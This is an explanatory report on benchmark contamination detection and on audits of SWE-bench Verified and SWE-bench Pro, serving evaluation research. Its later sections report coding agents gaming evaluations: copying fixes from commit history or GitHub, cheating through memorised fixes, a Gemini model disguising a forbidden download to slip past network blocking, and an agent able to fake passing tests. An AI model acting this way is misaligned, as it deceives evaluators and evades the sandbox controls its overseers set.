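If the order of the items is arbitrary, a very low p-value is close to proof that the model trained on the file in that order. A high p-value doesn't rule out that the model trained on a few copies of the file, a paraphrase, or a copy with the items in a different order. The test also requires the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies, which many hosted models don't provide. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark makers to shuffle their items before publication and to say that they did, so that the test will be valid.

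### Asking the model to complete hidden text

Benchmark makers can prepare for an audit by placing a canary string, a long random identifier that appears nowhere else, in every file. A tester later gives a model the beginning of the string and asks for the rest. A random string of 32 hexadecimal characters has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a model that completes it correctly has seen the string before.

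A model that can reproduce a benchmark's canary string may not have seen the questions, because people sometimes quote the string when they discuss the benchmark. Failure to reproduce it is even weaker evidence that the model has not seen them, since the model may have read the file without memorising the string, or trained on a copy from which someone had removed it. Developers can also use the string to prevent contamination, by searching for it and deleting any document that contains it. This filtering misses copies without the string, and it removes the evidence that the test relies on.

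Even if a benchmark has no canary, a tester can give the model the first half of a test item and check whether it supplies the second. OpenAI used a more elaborate version of this test on SWE-bench Verified. Reproducing an unusual name, a list of odd numbers and the exact wording is strong evidence of exposure, whereas completing a common phrase is not. Running the same test on newly written items shows how often a model guesses the ending correctly. Oren and colleagues point out that these methods don't guarantee a limit on false alarms and detect only strong memorisation. They can miss a model that gains from a leaked item but can't recite it.

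### Comparing old items with new ones

Other methods test whether exposure affected the score. If a benchmark keeps adding dated items, the tester can compare the model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. A higher score on the older items may be due to contamination.

Suppose a model scores 70% on 300 older problems and 60% on 300 newer ones. The gap is 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance, but the newer problems may be harder. To check this, the tester also runs an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. If that model scores 50% and 42%, the newer problems are evidently harder, which could account for eight of the ten points. The remaining two points are well within the noise. Without the older model, the ten-point gap would have looked like good evidence of contamination.

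Detectors can also miss contamination. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that scores on questions built from the same source by different methods can show very different patterns over time. When a language model wrote the questions from papers, scores did not fall after the cutoff, even though the older papers were known to be in the training data. The new wording may have made the memorised text less useful. Steady scores across the cutoff therefore don't prove that a model is uncontaminated. The cutoff may also be vague, because fine-tuning can add material newer than the date a developer announces.

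Another approach is to write a new version of an old benchmark. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some model families scored lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time scored about the same on both sets.

This comparison also requires the two versions to be equally difficult, which writing problems in the same style doesn't guarantee. Wrong answer keys, for example, can lower scores on one version more than the other. Vendrow and colleagues found that 9% of the GSM8K questions they checked were faulty. If only 2% of the new questions were faulty, and a model that had seen neither version got no credit on faulty questions, it would score about seven points higher on the new version. A model whose old score was raised seven points by contamination would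 then show no gap. The best evidence of equal difficulty comes from test-takers who have seen neither version, such as people or a model trained on data without GSM8K. Scores can also differ by chance. With 1,319 old problems, 1,000 new ones and scores near 80%, a gap has to exceed about 3.3 points to be statistically significant.

A new version of a benchmark can also become contaminated once it is public, so many benchmark makers now replace items continually instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, as an example. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, describes LiveBench as limiting contamination by drawing on recent sources. Models are less likely to have seen new items in training, but each batch may differ in difficulty from the last, so a change in score between batches is hard to interpret.

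### An audit of 25 models

In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested how well detectors work outside the experiments that introduced them. They ran three methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where they knew what the models had trained on. Of 335 results, 201 (60%) were correct, and the rest were wrong or inconclusive.

The three methods all need the model's probabilities:

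- **LLM Dataset Inference** combines several membership scores and tests whether the suspect items look more familiar to the model than a reference set of unseen items.
- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** creates its own reference set. A small model writes new endings for real texts, and the method checks whether the audited model's probabilities help to tell real endings from artificial ones.
- **CoDeC** shows the model another item from the same dataset before each test item. The extra example usually helps a model that doesn't know the dataset. If it lowers the model's confidence on more than 80% of items, CoDeC reports contamination.

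The table gives the number of correct results in two of the experiments. One used the Pythia models and the Pile, the public text collection they were trained on. The other used OLMo 2, which was trained on GSM8K's training questions but not on its test questions, MMLU, or DROP, a reading test. The last two rows show what a detector would score by ignoring the model and always giving the same answer.

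| Detector | Pythia (32 checks) | OLMo 2 (18 checks) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 | 12 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 | 13 |
| CoDeC | 16 | 9 |
| Always "contaminated" | 16 | 3 |
| Always "clean" | 16 | 15 |

On the Pythia models, CoDeC reported contamination every time, so it did exactly as well as a detector that cannot say anything else. On OLMo 2, always answering "clean" would have beaten all three methods. (Post-Hoc Dataset Inference could not run on three of the 18 checks, because the GSM8K test set was too small.)

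LLM Dataset Inference did well on the Pythia models because the suspect and reference texts came from the same source. On OLMo 2, it wrongly flagged the training questions of MMLU and DROP at all three model sizes. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that a benchmark's training and test questions can differ in difficulty or style, and that this difference, rather than exposure, triggered the false flags. In a separate test, the method missed MedQA's training questions on all seven medical models.

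These errors make results on commercial models hard to interpret. The method flagged most of the model families that the researchers tested on GSM8K's training questions, but not Google's Gemma 3. The researchers infer that Gemma 3 probably did not train on those questions, but the lack of a flag is weak evidence because the method often missed known exposure. Even a correct flag would not imply wrongdoing, since GSM8K's training questions are meant for training models.

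The researchers followed earlier work in counting any p-value below 0.1 as a detection, which adds to the false alarms. Even if every comparison were valid, an auditor who checked 20 clean benchmarks would have an 88% chance of flagging at least one.

### How later training hides the evidence

Detection can also fail because of what happens to the model after the leak. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* tested ten detectors on models that had trained on half the questions from each of six reasoning benchmarks. The researchers measured how often a detector gave a seen question a higher score than an unseen one. The rate would be 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing.

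Five of the ten detectors performed close to chance from the start, at 50% to 56%. The table shows the four best detectors before and after reinforcement learning on other questions.

| Detector | After contaminated fine-tuning | After clean reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA (uses a reference model) | 89% | 80% |
| Loss (average probability) | 75% | 61% |
| Min-K% | 75% | 61% |
| Max-K% | 70% | 52% |

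With more reinforcement learning, the last three fell almost to chance, but the contaminated model kept most of its advantage on the tests. The paper reports a remaining inflation of 7.1 points, measured against a clean model that had no reinforcement learning. The advantage over a clean model with the same training is 5.0 points.

The researchers traced the lost signal not to forgetting but to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how much a single update can change the model. The loss detector's performance fell by 14 percentage points with clipping and by only two without it. Because reinforcement learning is a normal part of building a reasoning model, a developer could hide an accidental leak without meaning to.

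When the contaminated fine-tuning came last, after the model had already learned to reason, the evidence was weak from the start. Average scores rose by 3 to 12 points across four models, but even LiRA was right only about 60% of the time. The training made the models more confident on unseen questions of the same kind as well as on the seen ones, so detectors had little difference to measure. Outsiders also lacked the worked reasoning the models had trained on, and had to use the models' own answers instead.

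### Invalid comparisons and underpowered ones

A detector may find nothing because the benchmark is clean or because it had little chance of detecting contamination. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) work out when each explanation is plausible in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* They separate two faults that audits often report together. In an invalid comparison, the clean and suspect items differ in content, so the detector picks up that difference instead of whether the model was exposed to the items. In an underpowered comparison, the items are comparable, but there are too few to detect contamination given the share that leaked.

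Adding items helps only when a comparison is underpowered. Suppose the model has seen neither the suspect items nor the clean ones, but the suspect items are more predictable by 0.2 standard deviations. With 100 items in each group, the gap is 1.4 standard errors and looks like noise, but with 1,000 in each it is 4.5 and looks like certain contamination.

A simple control can expose this fault. The auditor trains a classifier to separate the suspect items from the clean ones from their text alone, without using the audited model. If the classifier succeeds, the two groups differ in content. When Shihab and colleagues took the groups from different text collections, a text-only classifier ranked a suspect text above a clean one about 95% of the time. When they split a single collection at random, the figure was usually close to the 50% expected by chance.

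For an underpowered comparison, the answer is a calculation. Let e be the difference between a detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations of the unseen scores. If the model has seen a share α of the items, the average score shifts by αe. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest share that m items can reveal is about

α = 2.486 / (e√m)

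With e = 0.5 and 500 items, the smallest detectable share is 2.486/(0.5 × 22.4), or 22%. If the model had seen only 50 of the 500 items, the audit would miss the leak about 70% of the time. Finding a 5% leak with the same detector would take nearly 10,000 items, which is more than most benchmarks have. The table gives the smallest share for other cases.

| Detector strength (e) | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
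|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1 | 11% | 8% | 4% |

These figures assume that the auditor knows exactly how the model scores on unseen items. An auditor who has to estimate this from 250 clean items should replace m with 1/(1/m + 1/250). For 500 suspect items, that gives 167, and the smallest detectable share rises from 22% to 39%. Even an unlimited number of suspect items would not bring it below 31%, because the estimate from 250 clean items would still be uncertain.

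The formula is also too optimistic for small audits. In nine valid set-ups, it gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 items for an 80% chance of detecting the leak, but the real chance was between 1% and 74%. Simulating the planned test on items of known status worked better. In eight of the set-ups, the simulations gave sample sizes of 30 to 120 items, and audits of those sizes detected the leak 79% to 92% of the time. In the ninth, the simulations led to a recommendation not to run an audit.

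The strength of a detector's signal depends on what leaked. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies of questions from SQuAD. On a standardised scale, the signal was 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for questions with their words in scrambled order. For answers without questions it was −0.01, effectively zero. An early experiment had seemed to detect the answers, but a model trained without them produced the same pattern. Testing more items will not reveal a leak that leaves no trace in what the auditor can observe.

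Outsiders auditing a closed model usually have neither items known to be in its training data nor comparable items known to be absent from it. This means they can't measure e, so they can't say how large a leak their audit would have missed, but they can report a range based on several plausible values of e.

### Whether a detected leak changed the score

A correct detection doesn't show how much the leak raised the score. Singh (2026) measured this directly in *LeakScale*, using 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task offered four possible values, and only a private record showed which was right. Singh trained two add-ons for the same model, one on the records for half the tasks and one on the records for the other half. Singh could therefore compare, on every task, a model trained on its record with one that wasn't, with no difference in difficulty.

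Without exposure, the models scored about 25%, which is what guessing would give. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 points, depending on the model and the programming language. Every add-on trained on the same number of examples, so the same amount of exposure can have effects that differ by a factor of three. Singh ran the add-ons at only 28% to 44% of full strength, so these gains don't show how much exposure would raise scores on real benchmarks.

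The experiment also shows a weakness in a common check, rewording the items to see whether the score falls. In one case, exposure added 3.22 points on the original tasks and 3.21 on the reworded ones. A tester comparing the two scores would have found no drop and might have declared the model uncontaminated, although the whole gain came from the leak. The check works much better when a model has memorised the text of a solution, as in the MATH experiment of Schaeffer and colleagues. Even then, a drop is evidence of exposure only if the reworded items are no harder than the originals.

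### What private test sets secure

Keeping the questions secret stops models from training on public copies of them, but not on their sources or on similar problems. To test a hosted model, the evaluator also has to send the questions to the company that runs it, which could keep them and train on them. Evaluators can ask the company to agree to delete the questions, but they usually can't verify that it did. Secrecy also makes it harder to correct the test, because outsiders who can't read the questions can't find wrong answer keys.

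A private set is most informative when compared with a public one. If the makers write 1,000 items, publish 500 chosen at random and keep the rest private, the two halves differ in difficulty only by chance. This solves the main problem with time splits and newly written versions, which is that the old and new items may differ in difficulty. It also provides the comparable unseen items that LLM Dataset Inference needs.

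The comparison still has limited power. Suppose a model has seen 20% of the public items, which raises its score on that half from 60% to 66%. The gap between the halves is about two standard errors, so it would reach the usual significance threshold only about half the time. No gap would appear if the model had learned from material that resembles both halves equally, such as semantic duplicates or the documents the questions are based on.

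## How the defects combine: the audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

A benchmark can have bad tests, leaked answers and a low ceiling at the same time, and each fault can hide the others. OpenAI encountered this with two programming benchmarks in 2026. In February it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July it withdrew that recommendation.

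### Tests that ask for more than the task does

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. It picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

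In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of the code that the task never mentioned. One task comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task is to make pylint's class diagrams show the types that programmers declare in their code. The hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the bug report. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, Python stops with an error before any test in the file can run.

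In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, checking features that the task didn't describe. For example, SymPy's maintainers had fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The benchmark's task describes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. Models often made the fix they were asked for and then failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had other faults.

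### What the models remembered

Some models passed tests like these anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from Django, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 named the parameter and correctly dated it to about version 4.1. Knowing a library's later versions is usually useful, but here it gave the model a detail that a programmer working on the code at the time could only have guessed.

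OpenAI then automated the search for this kind of knowledge. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to get another model to output details it had memorized. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. An AI judge rated how much new detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not leaked the answer to the target model.

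OpenAI published one example from each model, and they are not equally convincing:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a task's identification number. It returned the gist of the bug report and the exact change to the code, which it could hardly have guessed.
- **GPT-5.2** received the number and part of the bug report's title. It reproduced the key line of the fix, including a condition that the title doesn't mention. But it put the line a step too early, where it would reject some valid logins.
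- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and several lines of code word for word. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were already in the code that every agent receives with the task. Remembering them shows that the model had seen the project's source code, but not that it had seen the fix.

The examples prove some exposure, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model could recall or a comparison with tasks too new for the models to have seen. The size of the effect on scores is therefore unknown.

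### Two readings of the same slowdown

If nobody can honestly pass the 82 flawed tasks, the effective ceiling is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same calculation and puts the flawed share at 16.4% of the benchmark.

Given that ceiling, the slowdown looks like rapid progress. If all the passes were on sound tasks, the failure rate on those tasks fell by more than two thirds in six months, from 10.4% to 3.2%.

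The 31 nearly impossible tasks, worth 6.2 points, allow the opposite reading. If the model that scored 80.9% had also passed 31 flawed tasks, only 74.7 points of its score would have come from sound ones, which is no better than the leading score six months earlier. But it was GPT-5.2 that passed the 31 tasks, and OpenAI gave no such count for other models, so we can't tell from the scores which reading is closer to the truth.

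The table uses invented models to show how the two faults interact.

| Model | Sound tasks solved (of 418) | Flawed tasks passed (of 82) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 376 | 0 | 75.2% |
| Model B | 401 | 0 | 80.2% |
| Model C | 401 | 50 | 90.2% |
| A perfect programmer with no inside knowledge | 418 | 0 | 83.6% |

Model B is close to the ceiling, so better skill could raise its score by at most 3.4 points. Model C is no more skilled than model B, but it has memorized details that the flawed tests require, so it scores ten points higher than model B and higher than the perfect programmer. Anyone who saw only the scores would probably conclude that progress had stalled and then resumed.

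### How later models scored 95%

Scores on SWE-bench Verified soon rose well above 84%. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's system cards, lists Claude Opus 4.8 at 88.6%, Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% and Claude Mythos 5 at 95.5%. Even if each model solved all 418 sound tasks, it would still have had to pass some of the 82 flawed ones to reach its score: about 25 for Opus 4.8, 52 for Mythos Preview and 60 for Mythos 5.

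Recall could explain some of these passes. In a separate test of whether models write secure code, the security company Endor Labs confirmed that Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, cheated on 38 of 200 tasks. Almost all of the cheating came from fixes memorised in training. However, *Section 6*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that Mythos Preview's SWE-bench results held up however strictly Anthropic filtered out suspected memorisation. This is good evidence against recall of whole fixes, but weaker evidence against recall of a single name such as edit_only, which leaves little trace in a patch.

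A model can also pass a flawed test by guessing the details that the task leaves out. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two AI judges to look for tests that require unstated details, and the judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks. The top 30 agents on the public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, compared with 88% of the rest. If a perfect programmer also passed 31% of OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks, the ceiling would be 83.6 + 0.31 × 16.4, or 88.7%. That is almost exactly Opus 4.8's score, but well below the other two scores. The 31% may include some recall.

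OpenAI's audit may also have been too strict for this calculation. The engineers looked for tests that reject correct solutions, but such a test can still accept other correct solutions. OpenAI calls the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", not just impossible. It also chose tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, which could include tasks that o3 sometimes solved.

The 84% figure is therefore too low to be a firm limit, and a score slightly above it doesn't prove that a model cheated. A score of 95% is harder to explain unless the model either remembered the maintainers' choices or was remarkably good at predicting them. To help distinguish the two, Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models to supply the unstated details from the bug report, with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times. A model that names get_annotation without seeing the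 code is probably remembering it.

### The second audit

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, and many of the tasks require changes to several files. Its maker, the data company Scale AI, gave each task a list of requirements in addition to the bug report, partly to avoid unfair tests. The paper *SWE-Bench Pro* describes all the tasks as human-verified and reports a best score at launch of 23.3%, by GPT-5.

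Before OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February, it had checked whether models had memorised the benchmark's answers. It found fewer cases than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But it had audited only SWE-bench Verified for faulty tests. After the best score on SWE-bench Pro reached 80.3%, within eight months of launch, OpenAI examined that benchmark's tests too.

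OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of 286 SWE-bench Pro tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In the first, AI agents investigated each task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the result as about 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

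Many of the faults were familiar. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test expected two. Other prompts pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. But the audit also counted low-coverage tests, which check too little of the requested feature and so let incomplete work pass.

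If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3%, at least 10.3 points of its score must come from broken tasks. Those points are not necessarily evidence of recall, because a model can pass a low-coverage test without inside knowledge. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-led review did so in 4.1%. If those tasks are not counted as broken, the broken share is 24.7% by the engineers' labels and 23.3% by the agent-led review's, and the minimum that needs a special explanation falls to 5.0 or 3.6 points.

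The engineers found 49 more broken tasks than the agent-led review. Low test coverage, which makes tasks too easy to pass, accounts for about 39 of that difference. The two reviews almost agree on how many tasks wrongly fail correct solutions.

### Answers in the commit history

Agents could copy the solution to a SWE-bench Pro task from the project's commit history, the record of every saved change. Each task's isolated environment contained the full history, including the later change that fixed the problem. VentureBeat reports that the company Datacurve found such cheating in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while most other models did not use the history. The leak therefore distorted comparisons between models as well as their absolute scores.

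Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its index of coding agents for this reason in mid-June 2026, a few weeks before OpenAI's retraction. It switched to DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which scored 73. Some of that change may reflect the different tasks. Datacurve had a commercial reason to criticise a rival test, although other groups found the same leak. The index has since changed again and now includes neither benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*.

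Removing the history does not prevent copying if an agent can reach the internet. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Scale AI staff, reports that one leading model copied reference fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. Copying therefore added about 114 solved tasks, or nearly 16 points if the run covered the whole benchmark. Marking every copied solution wrong would have tripled that estimate, because the model could solve most of those tasks without copying.

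Epoch AI already removes later history and blocks network access when it runs SWE-bench Verified. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar changes to the center's own copy of SWE-bench Pro and warns that stronger models may find other ways around them. Dan and colleagues saw one such attempt when a Gemini model disguised a forbidden download as traffic to the one address it was allowed to contact, but the system blocked the request.

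### How far to trust the audits

The first audit examined only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was much better at finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient, like those the UTBoost team had found in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The 59.4% figure also doesn't apply to the other 362 tasks, where faults that block a correct solution are probably rarer.

In the second audit, the engineers reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged. Mixing in some sound tasks would have shown how often the engineers called a good task broken, and reviewing some of the 445 unflagged tasks would have shown how many faults the filter missed. OpenAI reports that the engineers and the agent-led review overlapped on the type of fault in only 74% of cases.

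OpenAI, which ran both audits, also competes on these benchmarks. In Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a Chinese news article, commenters accuse OpenAI of rejecting SWE-bench Pro because a rival's model, Grok 4.5, had just overtaken OpenAI's. OpenAI did have something to gain, since R&D World lists its GPT-5.5 at 58.6% on the benchmark and Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 80.3%. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, adds that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks in either audit, so outsiders can't check them.

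But other groups have reached similar results. One independent audit of all 731 tasks estimated that 15% to 24% are unsolvable. The table compares the more detailed reviews by each task's main fault, excluding faults in the grading software.

| Review of SWE-bench Pro | Tasks that may reject correct work | Tasks that may accept incomplete work |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agent-led review | 23.3% | 4.1% |
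| OpenAI, engineers | 24.7% | 9.4% |
| Dan and colleagues | 21.3% | 4.7% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 35.3% | not measured |

Dan and colleagues' work is the most useful check on OpenAI's motives, because Scale AI had a strong reason to defend its own benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a higher share of tasks, partly because they counted a task if even one reasonable fix would fail. When they tested their judges on tasks of known status, the judges caught 89% of the tasks that people had identified as unfair and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones, though all of the sound tasks came from SWE-bench Verified.

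They then tested the flags on SWE-bench Verified by running code. An AI model loosened the flagged tests, and 61% of 2,186 patches that had failed now passed. Loosening any test lets more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. The difference supports the flags, but some of the newly accepted patches are probably wrong. Counting all the newly accepted patches as correct would credit each of the top 30 agents with solving 33 to 60 more tasks and change the rank of 28 of them.

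### What remained after repairs

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks in SWE-bench Pro and removed 89. For most of the unfair tests, they added the missing requirement to the instructions and left the test unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then had to solve the task from the new instructions. They had to remove most of the tasks with inadequate tests. In one such task, the tests accepted a data cache that never stored anything.

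On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, failing four, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%. Each task was solved by at least one model, so none is impossible. With fair tests, the benchmark was close to saturation, though it had seemed to leave the best models 20 points of room to improve.

The whole rise in scores can't be attributed to the repairs, because clearer instructions make a task easier and the models tested were newer. The team also used failures by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find some of the faults, which may have favoured those two models. The public fixes are older than the models, so blocking internet access doesn't rule out memorisation. Leading models can pass nearly all of these tasks, but the new scores don't measure how well they would do on unfamiliar ones.

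### An order of checks

The two audits suggest an order in which to check a benchmark of this kind:

1. **Close the leaks in the test environment.** Remove later history, block the internet and grade each patch in a fresh copy of the project. Dan and colleagues found that an agent could otherwise replace Python itself with a script that prints "PASSED".
2. **Run an empty patch and the reference fix on every task.** *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) lists a task in SWE-bench Verified, astropy-7606, whose own reference fix fails.
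3. **Look for tests that are too strict or too lenient.** Have engineers solve a random sample of tasks without seeing the tests or the fix, and try plausible wrong patches. The sample should include tasks that models pass.
4. **Estimate the ceiling and test for recall.** Check whether models pass tests that demand unstated details, and whether they can supply those details without seeing the code.
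5. **Repair the benchmark, run the models again and only then interpret the scores.** Gaps between models, sampling noise and saturation mean little while the earlier faults remain.

The leaks come first because they hide unfair tests. An agent that copies the reference fix will pass even a test that rejects other correct fixes, so an audit that starts from failed tasks may never look at that task.

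Testers should check for unfair tests before they check for recall, because unfair tests show where to look for it. Until someone notices that the pylint task never mentions get_annotation, a model that uses the name just looks like a good programmer. Testers should also keep the original flawed tasks after repairing them, because once the instructions state the missing name, a pass no longer shows whether the model already knew it.

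Interpretation comes last because a plateau is ambiguous. When progress on SWE-bench Verified slowed, OpenAI rightly inspected the failures before deciding that progress had stalled. But it then recommended a replacement that it had checked for memorised fixes but whose tests it had not yet audited, and it had to retract the advice five months later.
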